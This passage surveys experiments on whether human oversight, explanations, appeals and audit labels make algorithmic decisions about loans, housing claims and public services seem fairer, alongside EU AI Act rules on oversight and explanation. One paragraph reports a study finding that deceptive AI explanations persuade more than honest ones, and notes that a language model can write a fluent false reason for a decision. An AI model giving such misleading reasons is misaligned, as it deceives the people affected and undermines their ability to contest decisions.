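An appeal brings in a reviewer after the refusal, and only if the claimant asks. With human oversight, a person reviews the program's result, or can at least step in, before the letter goes out. The claimant doesn't have to do anything, but she may never learn whether anyone looked at her case.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether having a person check the algorithm makes decisions seem fairer. Human oversight made no measurable difference in an experiment on loans, but in one on public decisions, people preferred an official and a program working together to either working alone. Much of this inconsistency arises because researchers use "human oversight" to describe very different jobs.

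### Four jobs with one name

In the housing office, the person could do any of the following:

- Decide with advice: a caseworker reads the claim, consults the program's score and makes the decision.
- Approve each output: the program drafts a decision, which goes out only when a caseworker signs it.
- Step in: the program's decisions go out by default, but a caseworker watches for problems and can stop or change any of them.
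- Supervise the whole system: a manager sets the program's goals and reviews monthly figures without seeing individual claims.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each output as "in the loop", one who can step in as "on the loop", and one who supervises the whole as "over the loop". A caseworker in the loop who has hundreds of refusals to sign may start approving them without reading them. Someone on the loop who watches for rare problems becomes less vigilant over time. A manager over the loop who sees only totals learns late, if at all, that the program has wronged an individual claimant.

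People also want oversight for different reasons. *Better Together*, an article on European AI law, identifies three in the literature: a person can correct errors and bias, be held accountable where an AI system has no legal liability, and bring empathy and an understanding of context. Only the first is mainly about accuracy. A claimant who wants accountability might accept a named manager who never reads her file, but a claimant who wants empathy needs a caseworker who reads it.

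### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
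- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

These are mostly powers to intervene. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum number of cases to check. The measures only have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

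As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and programs that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so it would probably cover the housing office's program. But if the office already uses the program when the rules take effect and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

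Article 14 also doesn't require the office to tell the claimant that a person could have overridden the program. If she never hears about this oversight, it might still prevent a mistake, but it can hardly change her view of the decision.

### A refused loan

The loan experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues is the most direct comparison of human oversight with explanations and appeals. They gave 267 people a story about Kim, who applies online for a bank loan and receives a refusal by email a few hours later. Four features of the story varied at random:

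- Explanation: Kim either received none, or learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval.
- Human oversight: the process was either fully automatic, or a bank employee checked the decision if the program's confidence was low.
- Appeal: Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh.
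- Stakes: the loan was for a house or a holiday.

This made 24 versions, with about 11 people in each. But the comparisons pool the versions, so the test of human oversight compares about half the participants with the other half.

Explanations raised informational fairness, accounting for about 22 per cent of the variation that the other features left unexplained. Appeals raised procedural fairness, accounting for 14 per cent on the same measure, and the two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, whatever the stakes and whether or not Kim could appeal. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence against an effect but can't exclude a very small one.

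The benefit of appeals is less impressive than it looks, because one of the seven questions about procedural fairness asked about the chance to correct the outcome, and appeals had by far their largest effect on that question. Even with an appeal, participants tended to deny that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, average ratings of voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one.

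When the researchers broke procedural fairness into its parts, they also found signs of a drawback to human oversight. Participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and slightly less free from bias, the two main parts of neutrality, when an employee might check it. In their written comments, 39 participants said using an algorithm helps remove human bias. But the researchers had not planned these tests and used a looser standard of significance than for their main results. They also tested many combinations of features and questions, so a few differences could have appeared by chance.

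In their comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had an employee, and 13 of those said that a person should always make the final decision. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. If so, a program with an employee in reserve would still count as not human. Participants may also have doubted that the employee ever looked at Kim's application.

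### Public decisions with more or less human work

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much work the person does. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and described three public decisions to each of them: where to expect violent crime, whom to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Every participant saw only one of four arrangements. An official decided alone, or always analysed the case as well as consulting the program, or usually relied on the program and only sometimes analysed the case, or had no part in the decision and could not override it. Average ratings from 1 to 7 were:

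| | Official alone | Program, and official always analyses | Program, and official sometimes analyses | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness: policing** | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| **Fairness: school admissions** | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| **Fairness: refugees** | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| **Fairness: all three** | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| **Perceived accuracy: all three** | 4.90 | 5.20 | 5.01 | 4.83 |

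People thought it fairest for the official and the program both to analyse every case. When the official analysed only some cases, people rated the arrangement about as fair as an official alone and only 0.20 points fairer than the program alone.

People rated the program alone only 0.07 points less accurate than the official alone, but 0.25 points less fair. Even if each point of perceived accuracy added a whole point of fairness, accuracy would explain only 0.07 of the 0.25 points, so most of the objection to full automation must have come from something else. Accuracy mattered more when a program joined an official who still analysed every case. Perceived fairness then rose by 0.31 points and perceived accuracy by 0.30, and in a mediation analysis, accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the gain in fairness. People seem to have wanted the program because it would reduce mistakes,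 and the official for other reasons as well.

In the robot court experiments, by contrast, perceived accuracy explained the largest share of the preference for human judges. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about predictions instead of court cases, and people may find it easier to believe that a program predicts as well as an official.

The belief that two analyses are more accurate than one may be wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, explains that when an AI system outperforms people, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate. It gives the example of a program that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 per cent correctly. A doctor who overrode the program at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 80 per cent. To improve on the program, the doctor would have to recognise which disagreements were the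 program's mistakes. The policy scholar Ben Green has argued that people often can't do the checking that laws require.

### Why the two experiments can both be right

The bank employee in the loan experiment checked only uncertain cases, so the closest comparison in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study is the official who sometimes analyses a case. Their results suggest that this kind of oversight should have a very small effect. Fairness ratings were 0.13 standard deviations higher with an official who sometimes analysed cases than with the program alone, and 0.36 higher with an official who always did, based on their working figure of 1.55 for the standard deviation.

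The two experiments conflict much less than their main results suggest. The loan experiment had 267 participants and an estimate near zero, so the true effect could plausibly be as large as about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. This result counts against an effect of 0.36 but is compatible with one of 0.13. Detecting an effect of 0.13 reliably would take more than 900 people for each version if everyone rated a single case.

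The amount of checking can't be the whole explanation. Yurrita Semperena and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a person supervised every decision, and people still did not see the process as fairer. Wang and colleagues also told participants that the decision was about them, which makes the experiment more relevant to the claimant than a story about Kim.

The type of task probably matters too. Nagtegaal (2021) asked public employees about decisions that managers make about them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that the employees thought a human decision fairer than a fully algorithmic one when the task was complex and hard to quantify, but thought the algorithmic decision fairer for simpler tasks. Their rating of a combination of human and algorithm fell in between and was not statistically different from their rating of a human alone. If this pattern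 holds more widely, adding a person should make a decision seem fairer when people think it needs judgement, but could make it seem less fair when they think it needs only arithmetic.

That would fit the loan experiment, in which many participants approved of the bank relying on facts such as income and credit score. The decisions Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied all involved predicting something harder to measure. A housing claim includes both kinds of task. The claimant may be happy for a program to add up her rent and income, but want a caseworker to judge whether her lodger has really moved out.

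### Whether people notice how much checking takes place

Another possible explanation is that people care more about who makes the decision than about how thoroughly that person checks the algorithm. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that support this. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the review was minimal.

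In these experiments the human decided with the algorithm's advice, as the officials did in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's mixed arrangements, but the bank's program made the decision itself unless it was uncertain. People might therefore see a process as fairer with a reviewer who reads almost nothing than with a careful employee who steps in when necessary, simply because they think of the reviewer as the one who decides. Nobody appears to have tested this by keeping the person's work the same and changing only who officially makes the decision.

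In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, however, the amount of work did matter. Participants rated an official who always analysed the case 0.36 points higher than one who sometimes did. One difference is that the 2026 experiments were about adjudication, and people may assume a judge takes each case seriously even when the description mentions only a brief review.

Chen and colleagues warn that the insensitivity they found makes "human-washing" possible, in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. The housing office could have a caseworker sign refusals without reading them, and its claimants might be satisfied until they found out.

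People seem to distinguish between a person who decides and one who can only intervene. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports surveys from before and after the boom about decisions such as medical diagnosis, hiring and prisoner release. In every scenario except hiring, fewer people in the later survey wanted AI to decide with a human ready to intervene. Support for a human deciding with AI assistance was more stable, though it fell for some of the most consequential decisions. The study's main analysis hides this difference because it combines the two options, which are conceptually similar.

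In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. The decision came from AI alone, from AI with human supervision, or from a human with AI advice. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly across these arrangements, but with only about 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only very large effects. In interviews, participants said they wanted human oversight to be meaningful and not just symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision so they could explain their circumstances, and afterwards so that it would be easier to appeal.

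These conversations would give the claimant a voice, which a caseworker who silently approves a refusal does not. They would also let her see that someone has considered her case. But some of what people want from a human checker may be possible without one. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons specific to the individual case largely closed the gap without any human checker.

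### Which person does the checking

The value of human oversight also depends on who provides it. In the policing scenario, participants rated a police officer deciding alone about as fair as the program alone (4.51 and 4.50). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects lost trust in the police after repeated abuses of authority. They also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local police employed too few Black officers.

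In the 2026 court experiments, human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a judge's review reassures people less if they expect judges to be biased too. But distrust of algorithms or officials doesn't follow a simple racial pattern. Black participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study gave higher accuracy ratings than others did, even to the program alone (5.34 against 4.68).

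The overseer's employer may also matter, since human oversight raised legitimacy in Martin and Waldman's study of public authorities but not in their surveys about companies. The housing claimant's trust in the office may therefore affect whether she welcomes a caseworker's check or sees it as one more obstacle.

### Keeping people who could take over

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats government use of AI as delegation, which means handing over a task without being able to watch closely how it gets done. This creates three risks: officials may not understand the AI's decisions, may be unable to challenge them, and may become so dependent on AI that they can't take the work back.

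The 1,198 participants, all in Britain, received descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described AI with the same benefits but included a warning about one of the three risks.

When people were told only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a 7-point scale, but their sense of lost control also rose by 0.36 points. Any of the warnings lowered trust below its level when officials did the work. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and around two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

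The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. Participants read that service would improve, and one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". Reading about officials who had become more efficient might have raised trust just as much. The warnings were one-sided, because no version mentioned comparable problems with officials, such as backlogs or prejudice. Still, people who read about both the benefits and a risk reacted mainly to the risk. When there was no warning, trust rose but perceived control fell, so an office that measures only trust could miss growing unease.

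Wuttke and colleagues did not test a human overseer, but the risk of dependency matters for all four kinds of oversight. To override a score, a caseworker must know how to assess a claim without it, and a stop button is little use if nobody can process claims once the program stops. If the city replaces most of its experienced caseworkers, the person who signs a claimant's refusal may never have decided a claim without the program.

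## Explanations and notices

A claimant never sees a caseworker check the program's score, and usually sees only the letter announcing the decision. Researchers and lawmakers call the information in such letters "transparency", but they use the word for texts with very different content. People consistently feel better informed when they get more information, but they don't reliably think better of the decision, because the information sometimes shows them something they object to.

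### Four letters about one refused loan

Suppose a finance company refuses a woman a home loan after a program assesses her application. The company could tell her any of four things (the details are invented):

- Notice: "An automated system decided your application."
- A general account: "The system learned from past decisions and looks at 11 facts about each applicant. Credit history counts most, then the size of the loan, then income."
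- Reasons for this decision: "We refused your application mainly because you missed four payments on an earlier loan and asked for $180,000 on an income of $3,500 a month."
- Advice: "We would have approved your application if you had asked for $150,000."

A person who receives only a notice that a decision was automated can object to the automation but to little else. A general account of how the system decides lets her object to a rule, such as one that counts old debts. The reasons for the decision in her case let her spot a mistake, such as missed payments that belong to someone with a similar name. She could follow advice on what to do next without ever learning about the missed payments.

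People can easily mistake a general account of how a system makes decisions for the reason behind a particular decision. For example, credit history may count most across all loan applicants, but a rejected applicant with a perfect credit history must have been turned down for something else.

Notice alone probably doesn't make a decision seem more legitimate. In Martin and Waldman's company surveys, respondents rated decisions with a notice as no more legitimate than decisions with no procedure mentioned.

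### What more information did for a refused loan

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, built a working loan program and varied how much they told people about it. They trained the program on a public set of home loan decisions, using 11 facts about each applicant, including income, credit history, education, marital status and gender. To rank the facts, they shuffled each one in turn among applicants and measured how much worse the program's predictions became. To produce advice, they found the smallest change to a single fact that led the program to approve the loan.

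The 397 participants read about other people's refused applications. One group learned only of the refusal. Each of the other groups received everything the group before it had, plus one more piece of information. Average ratings from 1 to 5, and the share of people who said they needed to know more before they could judge the procedure, were:

| | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
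|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal only** | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| **Plus the applicant's 11 facts** | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| **Plus their order of importance** | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| **Plus three changes that would have led to approval** | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Informational fairness rose by almost a point from the first group to the last, and trust by half a point. No single addition raised trust significantly. The second group was also the first to learn that a program had made the decision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that notice from the effect of the facts.

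No group received reasons in the strict sense, since the order of importance described the program in general. Some people who had seen the order still asked why the company had refused the loan. Nobody who had also seen the advice asked, so people seem to have read the advice as a reason.

Schoeffer and colleagues also used a statistical model to split the effect of each extra piece of information on trust:

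through informational fairness: 0.37 × 0.78 = 0.29

directly: −0.09

total: 0.29 − 0.09 = 0.20

On this reading, information raised trust by making people feel better informed, but something else about the information lowered trust slightly. This negative direct effect is uncertain because it depends on the 0.78, which is only a correlation between two ratings. If the true figure were 0.54, the direct effect would be zero.

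Participants' comments are better evidence that the information raised doubts. Among those who objected to some of the facts, 72 per cent called them irrelevant to whether someone repays a loan, and 28 per cent thought using them was morally wrong, mostly for gender, education and marital status. Several assumed that a program that considers gender must be using it against women. Learning that gender came last in the order reassured many of them, though others still objected to its being included at all.

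This experiment also didn't measure whether people thought the procedure was fair, which is different from feeling informed. A pilot by Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) measured this in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*. Ratings of procedural fairness averaged 3.28 with the facts alone and 3.91 with the order and the advice added. But the pilot had only 58 participants, and the difference was no longer clearly significant after adjustments for characteristics such as gender.

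Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, came closer to studying affected people. They invited 801 people to apply for well-paid places in future market research and had an algorithm select among them. Some applicants were told how the algorithm worked, and some dealt with a more humanlike version. Both changes mainly affected informational and interpersonal fairness. This fits the loan experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues, in which explanations raised informational fairness, while the right to appeal raised procedural fairness.

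### Explaining a division, then letting people change it

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied people who had to live with the result, although the stakes were only snacks and drinks. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 people used Spliddit, a website that divides goods by algorithm, to share out food they would take home. The session had three stages, each followed by the same survey:

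1. Everyone privately gave points to the items they wanted, and the algorithm assigned the items.
2. Participants saw a diagram of how the algorithm worked, then a table of everyone's points and who had received what.
3. Each person tried out other divisions on screen, and the group discussed whether to change the result.

Lee and colleagues report ratings separately for people who had started out thinking the result fair and those who had not. The first set rated their own share 0.61 points lower after the explanations, and the second rated theirs 0.48 points higher. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Combining the two sets removes that problem. The averages, from 1 to 7, are then:

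| | Algorithm's result | After the explanations | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own share is fair** | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| **Group's result is fair** | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanations made little difference on average, but the chance to change the result raised both ratings by more than 0.8 points. It helped most among people who had been dissatisfied at the start. Those who had been satisfied returned to about their original ratings.

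In interviews, participants said that the diagram alone had not made them trust the algorithm or see its results as fair. They were not surveyed between seeing the diagram and seeing the table, so the finding that clear standards don't help by themselves depends on what they remembered afterwards.

The table had a stronger effect, in both directions. Some people who had missed out on their favourite item felt better on seeing that everyone had received items of similar value. Others had assumed everyone was as lucky as they were, and found out otherwise. Eight participants decided they disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness. It chose the division with the highest product of everyone's points, so it would give two people 700 and 400 points' worth of food (a product of 280,000) rather than 520 each (270,400). Someone who cares most about equality would choose the equal split.

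Only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything in the third stage, so most people gave higher ratings to a result that had stayed the same. Their ratings can't have risen because the outcome improved, though believing that the result was accurate might explain part of the rise. Seventeen participants said they had tried other divisions and realised that the algorithm's might be the best available. Others valued the discussion, in which people acknowledged one another's wishes. The experiment can't separate these reasons. It also can't show how much discussion alone would have raised ratings, because every group went through the stages in the same order.

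The housing office can't let claimants redistribute its budget among themselves, but it could let the claimant enter a different income or remove the lodger and see what the program would decide. That might give her the same chance to convince herself that the answer is right, and it would quickly show her if the answer is wrong.

The explanations also made it harder for some participants to object, an effect that fairness ratings could easily miss. Eleven participants found it hard to argue against the algorithm's numbers, and seven found it hard to tell their group they were unhappy when the table showed they had done well. A claimant who receives a precise score may likewise stop objecting without being persuaded.

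### Access to the algorithm or an explanation of the decision

A city could publish its algorithm instead of explaining each decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two approaches in hypothetical cases of visa refusal and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision affected trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official. But the results differed between the visa case, where officials had little discretion, and the fraud case, where they had a good deal.

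Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* page, part of an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the code mattered too. The evidence is therefore stronger for explanations than for access. This makes sense because an applicant can check a stated reason against her own life but probably can't read the code. Access may still reassure her if she expects journalists or experts to examine it.

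Henning and Langenbach provide the strongest evidence that the reasons given for a decision should address the individual's case. Their 4,250 participants matched the German adult population on age, gender and education, and each of the ten versions of the experiment had more than 400 people. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to a sister, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. They rated decisions as fairer when the reasons applied the rules to the person's own case than when the reasons were more formal and abstract or when no reasons were given. Case-specific reasons raised perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones.

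Two studies suggest that explanations have more modest effects. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) found that explanations reliably made people more accepting of algorithms but left some concerns in place, especially about privacy. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested explanations based on the customer's profile, using a real investment platform. These explanations did not generally make customers follow the recommended portfolio. Whether customers were using a phone and whether they were new to the platform mattered more. However, the study tested recommendations, which investors can ignore, rather than binding decisions such as the refusal of a claim.

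### When an explanation lowers acceptance

An explanation can lower acceptance by revealing a factor that people consider irrelevant. A refused applicant who knows nothing about the program may assume that it used her income and debts. If the letter then mentions her marital status, she has a new grievance. In the 2022 loan experiment, participants questioned even sensible advice when it conflicted with what they expected. Some couldn't see why buying in a different area would make an applicant more likely to repay. Others noticed that the length of the loan ranked near the bottom in importance, yet changing it would have been enough for approval. When the required change in income was tiny, some thought it too small to justify a refusal.

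Explanations can also make a loss easier to see. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Kizilcec of an algorithm that adjusted the grades students gave one another. Explaining how the adjustment worked raised trust, but showing students their original grades alongside the adjusted ones lowered it among those who had expected to do better. These students could now see what they thought they had lost, and Folger's theory predicts resentment in that situation.

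The right amount of detail may depend on whether the outcome surprises people. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations*, a 2026 experiment with 227 users of a dating site, found that detailed explanations raised trust when matches were better or worse than expected, while short ones worked better when matches were about as expected. The result is only suggestive because each of the experiment's nine versions had about 25 people, but it fits the older finding that people look for reasons when news is bad or unexpected. If the pattern holds, refusal letters would need more explanation than approval letters.

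Information can even change the standard people use to judge fairness. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about programs that detect cancer in patients of two races. When participants had no information about how well separate programs worked for each race, they thought it fairest for a joint program, used for both races, to be equally accurate for each. When they learned that the separate programs differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer for the joint program to keep that difference. The researchers recruited through a computer science department and data science groups, so other people might react differently.

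Lower acceptance is sometimes the right result, because a good explanation of a biased program should make people think less of it. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest testing explanations on both a trustworthy and an untrustworthy program to see whether people can tell the two apart. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that they can. When a program used a protected characteristic directly, explanations alone made people less likely to think that it worked well. When it used a proxy, meaning a fact that stands in for the protected characteristic, people became warier mainly if the researchers also told them about the bias. A claimant who reads that her postcode counted against her may not know that postcodes in her city closely follow race.

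Claims that explanations make AI fairer should be treated with caution. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 papers on explainable AI in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI*. They found seven common versions of the claim and raised caveats about them.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real one (being in a rush) and some with an empty one (having to make copies). The share of people who agreed was:

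| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| **Large favour** | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the theory that people examine an explanation carefully only when they have cause to. Losing a loan or a month's rent is surely cause enough, so an empty explanation should have little effect on a refused applicant.

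Henning and Langenbach included a version of the empty reason in their experiment. They told some participants only that the authority had decided according to the "applicable regulations", which is true of any lawful decision. They showed others the rule but not how it applied to the person. These abstract reasons didn't work as well as individual ones, so for decisions of this kind, much of the benefit must come from the content of the reason rather than the fact that the authority gave one.

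An explanation might make people warmer towards a program without teaching them much about it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely knowing an explanation is available can give consumers a false sense that they understand an algorithm, and lead them to rely on it without good reason. *AI algorithm transparency pipelines for trust not prisms* concludes that transparency signals an organisation's accountability as well as helping people understand. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi found that explanations increased acceptance mostly by improving attitudes towards the systems, and less by changing people's beliefs.

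Language models can write every claimant a clear, personal letter with little effort from the office, so claimants will learn little from the letter about how the office regards them, just as they learn little from a program's automatic politeness. The content could still help. Some participants in the 2022 loan experiment asked for less formal wording, and a model could turn a list of 11 facts into two plain sentences.

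A language model can write a convincing reason for a decision that isn't the real one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a 2024 study, found what its title states, and also that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. That study concerned the truth of claims, and we don't yet know how refused applicants respond to reasons written by a language model. An experiment could tell some applicants which factor decided their case and send others an equally fluent letter about a factor that made no difference. If both groups accepted the refusal equally often, acceptance would be a poor measure of an explanation's quality. There is also a moral objection to misleading people.

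### What Article 86 entitles a person to

The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", which means at least a general account of how those decisions are made. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by entitling people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

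Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a caseworker took part. It is subject to exceptions in other laws and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It does not expressly entitle anyone to a new decision or to advice on what would change the result. Henning and Langenbach noted that an earlier draft did not specify how to provide the explanation. An office might therefore try to satisfy the article with a formal paragraph, although their experiment suggests that claimants would find individual reasons fairer.

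It is unclear whether the right applies yet. Under the AI Act, Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation that postponed Article 14 was aimed at the requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, so Article 86 may already apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems appear to be among those postponed. An office could argue that its program won't count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that it owes the claimant no explanation under this article until then.

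## Audits, certification labels and who issues them

A claimant can learn something about her own case from a refusal letter, but she usually learns nothing about it from an audit, which is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. She takes no part in the audit, and if she hears of it at all, it is through a published report, an entry in a public register or a label on the office's website. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such labels raise trust. They also measure what people think of a labelled system before it decides anything about them, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to a refusal.

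### How an audit works

An organisation can audit its own system, hire a contractor to do it, or submit to an independent outside body. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, describe the process behind the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed for digital services:

1. An organisation volunteers a product and agrees with outside auditors on what they will examine.
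2. The auditors check the product against 35 criteria, which cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.
3. They report on each criterion, and a separate committee of auditing experts checks the report.
4. The organisation fixes whatever falls short.
5. The organisation may then display the label for three years, with two audits during that time.

In an appeal, a reviewer considers whether the office was right to refuse one claimant, and may be able to pay her, while auditors consider whether the program meets the criteria across all its work. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while the standard allows 3 per cent (invented numbers). The program passes, and 200 people still have a wrong decision. But by comparing thousands of claims, auditors can find problems that no claimant could see, such as the program giving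 lower scores to people from certain postcodes.

A government can audit its AI systems thoroughly and still give claimants nothing they can use to challenge a decision. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, suggest asking four questions about any rule on AI: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. Registers and audits can cover the first two without covering the others. In North Carolina, agencies already have duties that make their AI systems visible to the state, but AI-specific ways for residents to challenge decisions are still advisory. The state also directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this direction creates no enforceable right.

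US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI systems since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for notice, human review, appeal and the chance to opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Someone could therefore have a right to appeal without knowing that AI had influenced the decision.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may build trust before people have any binding way to challenge a decision. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk to test. They interviewed nine members of a state council and reviewed 49 documents from 19 states, so their evidence covers what the rules provide but not what residents think of them.

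### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If it selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women (invented numbers), the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. A woman the tool rejects can learn from the summary that it selects women less often, but not whether it would have selected her if she had been a man. The law sets no ratio at which the employer must stop using the tool. Gaikwad and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say the audits established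 compliance with a procedure but left remedies to other mechanisms.

Publishing the ratio could reassure applicants or give them a new grievance, as happened when participants in the loan experiment learned that the program considered gender. A label shows only that a system passed, so it leaves out this kind of detail.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population on age and gender. Each person picked one important use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one minor use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same two systems again, this time on the understanding that both had earned it. The averages were:

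| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, important use** | 49.37 | 58.49 |
| **Willingness to use, important use** | 52.89 | 61.30 |
| **Trust, minor use** | 66.72 | 73.29 |
| **Willingness to use, minor use** | 71.54 | 76.15 |

Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. They divided the average rise in ratings by how much the rise varied from person to person. Researchers who compare separate groups usually divide by how much the ratings varied. Calculated that way, the rise in trust for important uses is 9.12 ÷ 30.76 = 0.30 standard deviations, and the four effects range from 0.18 to 0.30.

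Even these smaller figures may be too high. The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which made the purpose of the study fairly obvious. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs, although the researchers say they designed and analysed the study independently.

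de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the main problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Their article, in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, reports three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that uses a program called MyJob to decide whom to interview. The third added programs that assess university applicants or recommend music and television series. The researchers measured trust in the program's competence, trust in its goodwill and integrity, and intention to use such programs. On scales from 1 to 7, the label raised average ratings by:

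| | Participants in the experiment | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, simple label** | 128 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| **Second experiment, simple label** | 232 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| **Second experiment, label listing seven principles** | 232 | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| **Third experiment, label listing seven principles** | 846 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

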